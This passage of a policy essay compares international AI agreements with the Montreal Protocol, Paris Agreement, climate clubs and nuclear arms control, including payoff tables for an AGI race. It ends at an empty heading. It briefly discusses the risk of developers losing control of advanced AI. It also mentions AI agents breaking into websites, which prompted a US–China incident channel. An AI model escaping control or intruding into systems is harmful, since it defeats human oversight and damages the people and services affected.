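### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

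The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, solved the problem of getting countries to join and stay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 197 parties and no withdrawals. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

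The Montreal Protocol at first covered only eight substances: five CFCs, used mainly in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of the CFCs and then halve it. As scientists learned more, the parties replaced the cuts with full phase-outs and added other substances. The table of contents in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) lists separate articles for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and for hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some of the earlier chemicals.

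Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output. These companies could also expect to sell the replacements. Not all of the replacements were ready when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but chemists knew which compounds to try, and the treaty assured manufacturers of a market. Consumers gave up very little, because a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold.

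The trade rules took away the advantage of staying out. Under the 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They also had to list products containing those substances, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of these from non-parties too. They were to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals. A later amendment banned all exports of CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1993. A country outside the treaty could then neither sell these chemicals to members nor buy them from members, and its remaining market shrank with each new member.

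Two other clauses made the trade restrictions fairer and harder to evade. One let a non-party keep trading if it followed the rules and submitted data to prove it. The other, in the amended text published by UNEP, treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. A government therefore could not join the mild treaty of 1987, ignore the later controls and keep all its trading rights. The Paris Agreement calls for each pledge to go further than the last, but a country that does not strengthen its pledge faces no trade restrictions under the agreement.

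Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply with most of the early controls. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the additional cost of switching. China and India had held back until then, and both joined within two years.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI most resembles CFCs in how few producers it has. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest features, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. However, a model is not used up the way a tonne of CFC is, and once a developer publishes its weights, anyone with the hardware to run it becomes a producer.

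AI has no short list of things to control. Schwab credits Montreal's success to scientists who gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, and her capability gates are meant to do the same for AI. She concedes that such benchmarks have been hard to set because models develop so quickly. The formula of CFC-12 doesn't change, but an AI model that passes a test this year may fail it next year, even without retraining, because the software around it has improved.

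The largest difference between CFCs and AI is that AI has no safe substitute yet. DuPont could stop making CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business by selling alternatives. The AI equivalent would be a model as useful as today's best that could not escape control or help anyone build a weapon, and no developer can promise one. Savage Minds cites the UN panel's finding that there is no technical guarantee that the most advanced systems will follow their instructions. Until researchers can build such a model, limits on dangerous AI will also limit useful AI.

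Trade limits are feasible for some of what AI needs. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips and cloud companies can refuse customers, but neither can do much about model weights that are already on the internet. A fund for poorer states exists only as a proposal. It would also serve a different purpose from the Montreal Protocol's fund, since most of those states have no dangerous production to replace.

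### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether a trade penalty could do for carbon dioxide what it did for CFCs. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, starts from what a country would do if it considered only its own interest. Each tonne of carbon dioxide causes a certain amount of damage worldwide, known as the social cost of carbon. A country that suffers a tenth of that damage will find it worthwhile to tax its own emissions at a tenth of that cost. In his simplified model, where damage is proportional to economic output, the rule is:

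domestic carbon price = country's share of world output × global social cost of carbon

The average world price then equals the global social cost multiplied by the sum of the countries' squared shares. With ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. With the real distribution of output, it is about 12%, so countries acting only in their own interest make roughly an eighth of the effort that would be best for everyone.

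An ordinary treaty improves on this only slightly. Two countries that cooperate will each take account of the damage to the other and raise their carbon price. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what any one of them would choose alone, and each gains more by dropping out while the others continue. Nordhaus found that when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. He also ran his full 15-region model without penalties, starting from a coalition that resembled Kyoto's original membership, and the coalition collapsed every time.

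His alternative is a club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or a permit system, and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join. It also benefits the countries that charge it, at least at low rates, so members have a reason to impose it. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, as Europe found when it restricted Russian energy.

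Surprisingly low tariffs worked at carbon prices up to $50 a tonne. At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or more brought every region into the club. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club mostly failed even with much higher tariffs, because the cost of joining exceeded the penalty for staying out. South Africa, with its carbon-heavy economy, joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, and China in 63%.

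Nordhaus presented this as an extended example, not a proposal. It assumes that governments rewrite trade law to permit the tariff and that outsiders don't retaliate. He warned that this approach could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. The model also leaves out any threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, and he noted that such a threshold would raise a different set of problems. Many people who want an AI treaty fear that kind of damage.

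### What an AI club would need

According to Nordhaus, a successful club needs a benefit that members can share, dues that each member finds worth paying, a cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. Chips look promising as a means of exclusion because American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies control so much of the supply. But unlike a tariff, which raises revenue, refusing to sell chips costs the seller money. The sellers' governments would need to value the agreement more than the lost sales, probably for years, while the excluded country built its own industry.

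They would also have to let outsiders in. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though it has changed which chips are covered several times. These controls handicap a rival, and there is no set of AI safety rules that China could adopt to have them lifted. A club would publish its conditions and supply any country that met them, as the Montreal parties did for outsiders who complied. The United States would have to accept the same conditions.

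Countries without chips could restrict access to their markets instead. The European Union, Japan and India could jointly refuse models from developers whose home governments stayed outside the agreement. A ban would deprive their own citizens and companies of useful products. A levy on foreign AI services would keep those products available and raise revenue, and it would be closer to Nordhaus's design. Members would still need to know whether a country was complying, and AI has no measure of that as simple as a carbon price.

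The penalty must also exceed what a country gains by staying out. In Nordhaus's model, a country that stays out saves only a modest amount by not switching to cleaner energy, but the tariff still stopped working at a carbon price of $100 a tonne. If the United States and China each expect a lasting advantage from being first in AI, a levy of a few per cent is unlikely to change their plans.

### How parties leave

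The Paris Agreement shows how little a departure can cost. Article 28 allows a party to give notice once the treaty has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect one year later. It needs no reason. The United States has now gone through the process twice:

- It gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and left on 4 November 2020, as 21st Century Chronicle reports. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on the day he took office, and the country was back in on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It had been out for 107 days.
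- It gave notice again on 27 January 2025, a week after Donald Trump returned to office, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). This withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is still outside.

The United States is also leaving the parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). This exit will be harder to reverse, because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement and lawyers disagree on whether a future president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin the convention. In UNFCCC's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, predicted harm to American jobs and living standards. That harm would come from a worse climate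 and lost business, since the treaty imposes no penalty on a country that leaves.

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of arms control and environmental treaties to see what an AI agreement could borrow. None of the treaties defines when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. The clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

| Agreement | Notice | Condition for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
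| Paris Agreement | 1 year | Three years after entry into force | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Four years after entry into force | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None beyond a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan, whose notice ended the treaty |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 6 months | "Extraordinary events" that endanger the state's supreme interests | Nobody; later treaties replaced it |
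| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | "Extraordinary events", explained to the UN Security Council | Nobody |
| Finke's proposed AI compute limit | 4 months | "Extraordinary events" | – |

The withdrawal clauses in the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol are almost identical, yet the United States has left Paris twice and no country has left Montreal. The difference must lie in what happens after a country leaves, or in how little it costs to stay. Requiring countries to give a reason for leaving offers limited protection. The United States used an "extraordinary events" clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's exit.

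Finke applies this to a five-year agreement among NATO members and China that caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. A simple expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect the cap to lapse would spend the five years preparing for its end. A condition based on the number of AI incidents has a different weakness, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately.

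Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. A country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to reach the cap and start building. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap just as the outsider switched on its machines. A longer notice period could leave the members behind. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

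This design conflicts with Schwab's advice. She wants countries to lose heavily if they leave, while Finke wants a legal way out because governments that may change their minds about AI are reluctant to sign without one. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's data centres, so a country that left would suffer mainly in reputation. The Montreal Protocol combined a simple legal exit with a heavy commercial loss for leaving. A compute cap could do the same if members stopped selling chips to any country that left, but the member most likely to sell them is the United States.

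### Binding law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already makes access to a regional market conditional on following binding rules. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the EU identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

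These powers go well beyond anything in the White House Accord or the Paris Call, but they apply to companies and don't constrain other governments. The law exempts military and national security uses, and it largely doesn't cover models that developers keep for their own research. A company can also choose not to offer a product in Europe. In July 2024, before the rules on general-purpose models applied, Meta withheld from the EU a forthcoming model that handled both images and text, though customers elsewhere could still have it. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

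## The case that AI and climate are different kinds of problem

Supporters of an AI version of the Paris Agreement and supporters of binding rules both assume that AI is similar enough to climate change for the record of climate policy to be a guide. A third group rejects this assumption, some because they think AI is the harder problem and others because they think it is the easier one.

Those who think AI is harder to govern than climate say that climate policy suffers from free-riding, while AI policy suffers from racing. Under Nordhaus's rule, a selfish country bases its carbon price on its own share of the climate damage, regardless of what its neighbours do. A racer speeds up when its rival does, because it thinks that being first brings a lasting advantage and being second a lasting loss.

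### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can make the argument more precise. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell below gives the ranks for country A, the other countries and humanity, in that order. The arrows go from short-run to long-run ranks.

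| Climate | Others cut emissions | Others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts emissions | 3, 3, 3 → 4, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 2 → 1, 3, 2 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1, 2 → 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 → 2, 2, 1 |

In the short run, A faces a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by polluting, whatever the others do. If they cut, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if they pollute, it gets 2 instead of 1. The others reason the same way, so everyone pollutes and gets 2, although each would get 3 if they all cut.

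In the long run, a stable climate becomes worth more to a country than anything it could gain by polluting while others cut. Country A then does best by copying the others, because if they cut, it gets 4 by cutting and 3 by polluting, and if they pollute, it gets 2 by polluting and 1 by cutting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country will cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same.

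The other table is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It has no arrows because act65 expects the ranks to stay the same.

| AGI | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| A races | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The two players rank the outcomes in the same order as in the short-run climate game. Joint restraint is best for humanity, but each player sees a better outcome for itself.

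According to act65, the climate game changes partly because damage accumulates. An overfished sea eventually benefits nobody, and a failing climate likewise reduces what a polluter gains. AI capability does not run out with use, and a leading developer may be able to extend its lead.

Repetition also helps, because countries can respond to one another. Suppose the ranks are real values and each side stops cutting for good once the other has polluted. In the short-run game, a country that keeps cutting gets 3 in every round, while a country that cheats gets 4 once and 2 from then on. If *d* is the chance that another round follows, cutting has an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating has 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cutting is therefore the better choice when *d* is above one half. Climate negotiators meet every year, and no single year's emissions decide the outcome. In the most pessimistic accounts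 of AGI there is only one round, so *d* is zero and the other side has no chance to respond to cheating.

The last difference is that rivals can tell little about how far ahead a developer is or how careless it is about safety, whereas anyone can see a fishery collapse.

This argument is too hopeful about climate. In Nordhaus's model, doubling the damage doubles the carbon price that a selfish country would choose, but it also doubles the price that would be best for the world, so countries do more but still free-ride. Cheaper solar panels also reduce the reward for polluting, and no comparable invention has made it easier to hold back on AI.

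The AGI half depends on a belief that the winner takes a lasting prize, perhaps an end to strategic competition or most of the wealth that automation creates, and that the loser might become permanently irrelevant. act65 points out that these expectations can drive a race even if they are false. Donald Trump evidently shares some of them. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that, after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

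### If the winner can lose control

There is a way out of the dilemma, which act65 calls an escape hatch. A racer wins the prize only if it can control what it has built, and racing leaves less time to learn how. Suppose that a lone racer loses control with probability *p* and then gets the worst outcome, 1, instead of 4. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

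Restraint is worth 3, while racing is worth 3.4 if the risk, *p*, is 20%. Once *p* exceeds one third, restraint is the better choice and AGI becomes a stag hunt as well.

This does not solve the problem of a rival that races. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so A will race too. A therefore has to guess what B will do. If A puts the chance that B holds back at *q*, holding back is better for A only when *p* × *q* is more than one third. A would have to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back if the risk of losing control is 50%, and more than five-sixths sure if the risk is 40%.

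Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore of limited use to a government that expects its rival to continue anyway. Several of act65's suggested remedies fit this calculation. Demonstrations that powerful models fail in ways their developers did not intend would raise *p*, and monitoring how much computing power a rival uses would give grounds for raising *q*. If rivals could steal or copy the winning model, the prize would shrink.

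The numbers are illustrative and only rank the outcomes, so there is no reason to think that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. If losing control counted as −100 instead of 1, a risk of about 1% would be enough to make restraint the better choice against a restrained rival. The table also gives two racers 2 each whatever the value of *p*, which is too high if either of them could lose control and ruin both. The players also have to estimate *p* for themselves. If each thinks its own engineers are more careful than the other's, both may race even when the risk is high enough that they should hold back.

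### A few developers or billions of emitters

The argument that AI is the easier problem starts from how few people would have to change what they do. Almost everyone who drives a car or heats a home adds to emissions, while a few companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models. In Nordhaus's model, the only stable coalitions of identical countries had two or three members, which is somewhat encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China.

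A more systematic comparison comes from Ojanen (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, which sets the risks of climate change and AI side by side on eight attributes that affect how they can be governed:

- scientific certainty;
- spatiality, or where causes and effects occur;
- temporality, or when they occur;
- linearity, or whether harm grows in step with its cause;
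- path dependence, or how far early choices limit later ones;
- accountability;
- capacity to address the problem;
- the costs involved.

Ojanen concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem because the conflict between generations is more evident. Many of the people who pay for emissions cuts today will die before most of the benefit arrives. People making decisions about AI now have more reason to expect to live to see the results.

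This finding supports only part of the claim that AI is easier. A conflict between generations makes governments reluctant to act early, but a government in a race may care a great deal about the near future and still keep racing. Ojanen also finds that both problems could lead to an irreversible outcome, through a climate tipping point or an advanced AI system whose aims conflict with those of people. Because these outcomes are uncertain, Ojanen recommends precaution for both.

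Having few players does not make a race safer, either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. The United States and China may be closely matched. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

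The few developers are also awkward parties to an international agreement. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that international organisations are ill-suited to the direct participation of companies and often strongly oppose it. The essay also argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Climate policy has met this obstacle too. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, attributes both risks partly to powerful companies pursuing profit. It describes the fossil fuel industry's attempts to play down global warming as one path that AI companies could follow. So the number of companies may matter less than their willingness to accept a loss.

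Most governments may not be racing. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Governments that thought AI decisive for their security would have bargained hard over their tier, and India, for example, would have contested its place in the middle one. Leicht takes their inattention as evidence that they had not grasped what was at stake. He also rejects the idea that a well-designed agreement could satisfy everyone's interests, because those interests will change as governments learn more about AI. The payoff tables leave out this change, since they assume that each player already knows how it ranks the outcomes.

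### Offers of restraint in 2026

Some developers have said publicly that they want the race to slow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, although his company had earlier dropped its pledge to pause. The two positions are compatible in the AGI table, where a player that refuses to hold back alone still prefers joint restraint to a race.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called on researchers to leave the "default path". A warning like this may persuade a competitor that *p* is high, but it gives them much less reason to believe that Meta will hold back, because a company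 can issue a warning and carry on as before.

The main development between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China. Trump and Xi agreed to start it in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

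Later that month, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced another exchange by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "super intelligence" or AI.

The channel needs a lot of preparation before it can work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental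 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Xi and Trump met there on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced a day later that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

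Bessent separated the agreement from the race, saying "We must stay ahead" in the interview that Frudd quotes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

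Rivals can cooperate on the topics of the dialogue without giving up any of the prize. Neither country wants terrorists to obtain a powerful model or a software accident to look like an attack. Human control of military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, but it does not require anyone to delay training the next model. The talks are therefore good evidence that the two governments can manage some dangers of a race, but not that they will slow it. The incident channel could still affect their calculations, because each report of an AI system that escaped control would give both sides the same evidence about *p*.

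McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Whether nuclear weapons are the better comparison

If the trouble with AI is a race between great powers, the nuclear arms race looks like a closer precedent than climate change. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They commonly justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to national strategy and could cause global harm.

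The institution they discuss most is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Stubb also has in mind. Under the bargain Just Security describes, countries share in the benefits of nuclear technology and in return promise not to turn it into weapons. An AI agency could offer a similar exchange. This would give poorer countries more than the Paris Agreement's peer pressure does, but they would have to want the benefits enough to accept the limits.

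In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is included in Hatz's review, say it refused because it believed the plan would cement American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. By the same reasoning, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that preserves an American lead.

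Even that uneasy balance may be unavailable for AI. A country that survives a nuclear attack can strike back, but act65 sees no equivalent response to a rival that reaches controllable superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested deterring rivals earlier, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each side would be able to attack the infrastructure the other's AI project needs, which would deter both from seeking dominance. The threat might discourage a race, but it would also give each government a reason to hide its data centres.

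Other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear technology at all. Just Security notes that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, while AI is a vague term for technology with a very wide range of uses. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and weaponised AI may be neither. Private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear programmes. The IAEA's founders had also seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

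Hatz accepts that there are many significant differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound too radical to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear policy, but a weaker reason to copy its institutions. The same reasoning applies to climate policy. AI negotiators can learn from the Kyoto Protocol that a binding target may keep the most important countries out, even if AI models have little in common with greenhouse gases.

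Leicht takes a lesson about timing from arms control. Reasoned argument had not been enough to produce the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It came four years after the First World War, once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht expects AI agreements to come about similarly, when leaders face a crisis or a cost they can no longer ignore, and to cover only that problem. His preferred example is the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one risk from one country. The United States, China and Russia all supported it, though it did not last.

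The US–China incident channel fits this prediction fairly well, since it is narrow and followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Leicht wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting. Perlo similarly advises drafting clauses early, but he hopes for a comprehensive treaty, which Leicht thinks governments will probably never agree on in advance.

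## Whether climate pledges have cut emissions

Slaughter expected competition between countries to make the Paris Agreement work, while Schwab thinks the agreement has failed. The evidence partly supports both views. Scientists now project much less warming by 2100 than they did in 2015, but nobody knows how much of that reduction the pledges caused. Global emissions have not fallen.

### Projected warming, then and now

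Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares where emissions are heading with where they would have to go to meet the Paris goals. Its projections of warming by 2100 have changed as follows:

| If governments... | Around 2015 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue their current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| deliver their pledges in full | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

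The figures for 2015 and 2025 come from IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025), and those for 2026 from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Even if governments also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added a total of 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

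If governments fully deliver their newest pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level. The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45%. Even on that path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, and it would return to 1.5°C by 2100 only if countries removed about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

### Why Paris cannot take all the credit

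Part of the apparent progress comes from how analysts calculate future warming. Most of the first pledges ended in 2030, so analysts estimating warming in 2100 had to guess what governments would do for the next 70 years. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015) estimated 3.5°C, or 3–3.5°C if countries also delivered the pledges that were conditional on, for example, foreign aid. The UN climate secretariat's figure at the time was 2.7°C. The figures differ partly because UNEP's was a level that warming had a two-in-three chance of staying below, while the secretariat's was a central estimate. The pledges have improved by almost a degree compared with UNEP's 3.5°C, but hardly at all compared with 2.7°C.

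Later revisions have moved the figures in both directions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method. The following year, the projection for the pledges got worse. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed this to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The 2026 report also says that the gap between governments' pledges and what their policies will achieve has narrowed, but mainly because the analysts removed the American pledge, so a government can apparently shrink the gap by dropping its pledge.

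UNEP has also changed the path it measures pledges against. Its 2026 report puts the gap in 2035 between the pledges and its most ambitious path at 16 billion tonnes. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the path in the previous year's report, which assumed that countries had begun cutting emissions in 2020. The old path was no longer possible because it was too late to make the additional 9 billion tonnes of cuts it required.

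Advances in technology, rather than pledges, may explain much of the real progress. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris conference. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that rates governments' climate policies, reports that clean electricity met all the growth in global demand in 2025. A government that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest option would probably build them without a pledge.

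However, public policy deserves much of the credit for cheap solar power. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power. More buyers allowed manufacturers to build bigger factories and learn from experience. These policies came before the Paris Agreement, and the few countries that paid the early costs made panels cheaper for everyone else.

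National climate laws also cut emissions before the Paris Agreement could have done so. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They found that each new law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year over its first three years and by 1.79% a year after that. By 2016, the laws were preventing 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked only for sudden drops in emissions in 41 countries and checked which of 1,500 policies could explain them. They found 63 large reductions, most of which followed a combination of policies rather than a single one.

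These studies show that governments can cut emissions when they legislate, but not that international pledges make them legislate. UNEP did report in 2015 that preparing the first pledges had led many countries to develop new climate policies. Since then, the share of global emissions covered by national net-zero targets has risen from zero to about 70%, and it seems unlikely that so many governments would have set them without the shared Paris goal. But nearly all of these targets fall due long after the politicians who set them will have left office.

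The timing of the progress weakens the case for the ratchet. In December 2015, Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming under current policies. Its latest figure is 2.7°C, but it says that global action has essentially stalled for five years. Most of the improvement therefore came before the first global stocktake in 2023. The first full Paris cycle has not visibly raised ambition, since the 2035 pledges that followed the stocktake left the group's projection of warming under government targets unchanged at 2.6°C.

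### Late pledges and the summit in Antalya

Governments were also slow to file those pledges. They were due on 10 February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties, some 6%, met the deadline. By the end of September, 60 parties had submitted or announced a plan, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). That was 31% of the parties, though they accounted for 63% of emissions. The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) gives the count at the end of August 2026 as 127 plans on behalf of 154 parties, or 79%. (The European Union files one plan for all its members.)

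Most governments eventually filed a pledge without the threat of a penalty, which supports Slaughter's case. The content of the pledges is less encouraging, since the UN climate secretariat calculates that the new plans would bring emissions in 2035 to 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if countries also delivered the conditional parts.

The parties had a chance to respond at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact" to set the political direction. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the talks overran by almost 50 hours and ended without agreement on the pact. The last draft accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C but didn't mention fossil fuels, although governments had ended the stocktake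 by calling for a transition away from them. The European Union, Britain, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the draft.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the pact's collapse. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels and a larger group that refused a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out while many developing countries were ready to accept a text despite disliking it. The conference decides by consensus, so a minority on either side could stop the pact.

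Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs or on the programme meant to raise ambition in cutting emissions, and put off both to the next session. This failure is less prominent but matters more for pledge and review, because more than ten years after Paris, governments still disagree about what a pledge should contain.

The conference did produce 46 decisions on other subjects, including climate finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that, outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035. AI diplomacy has so far taken this second route. A universal AI agreement that worked by consensus would let any country veto every attempt to strengthen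 it, including the United States, China and countries with no AI industry.

### Experiments on pledging and review

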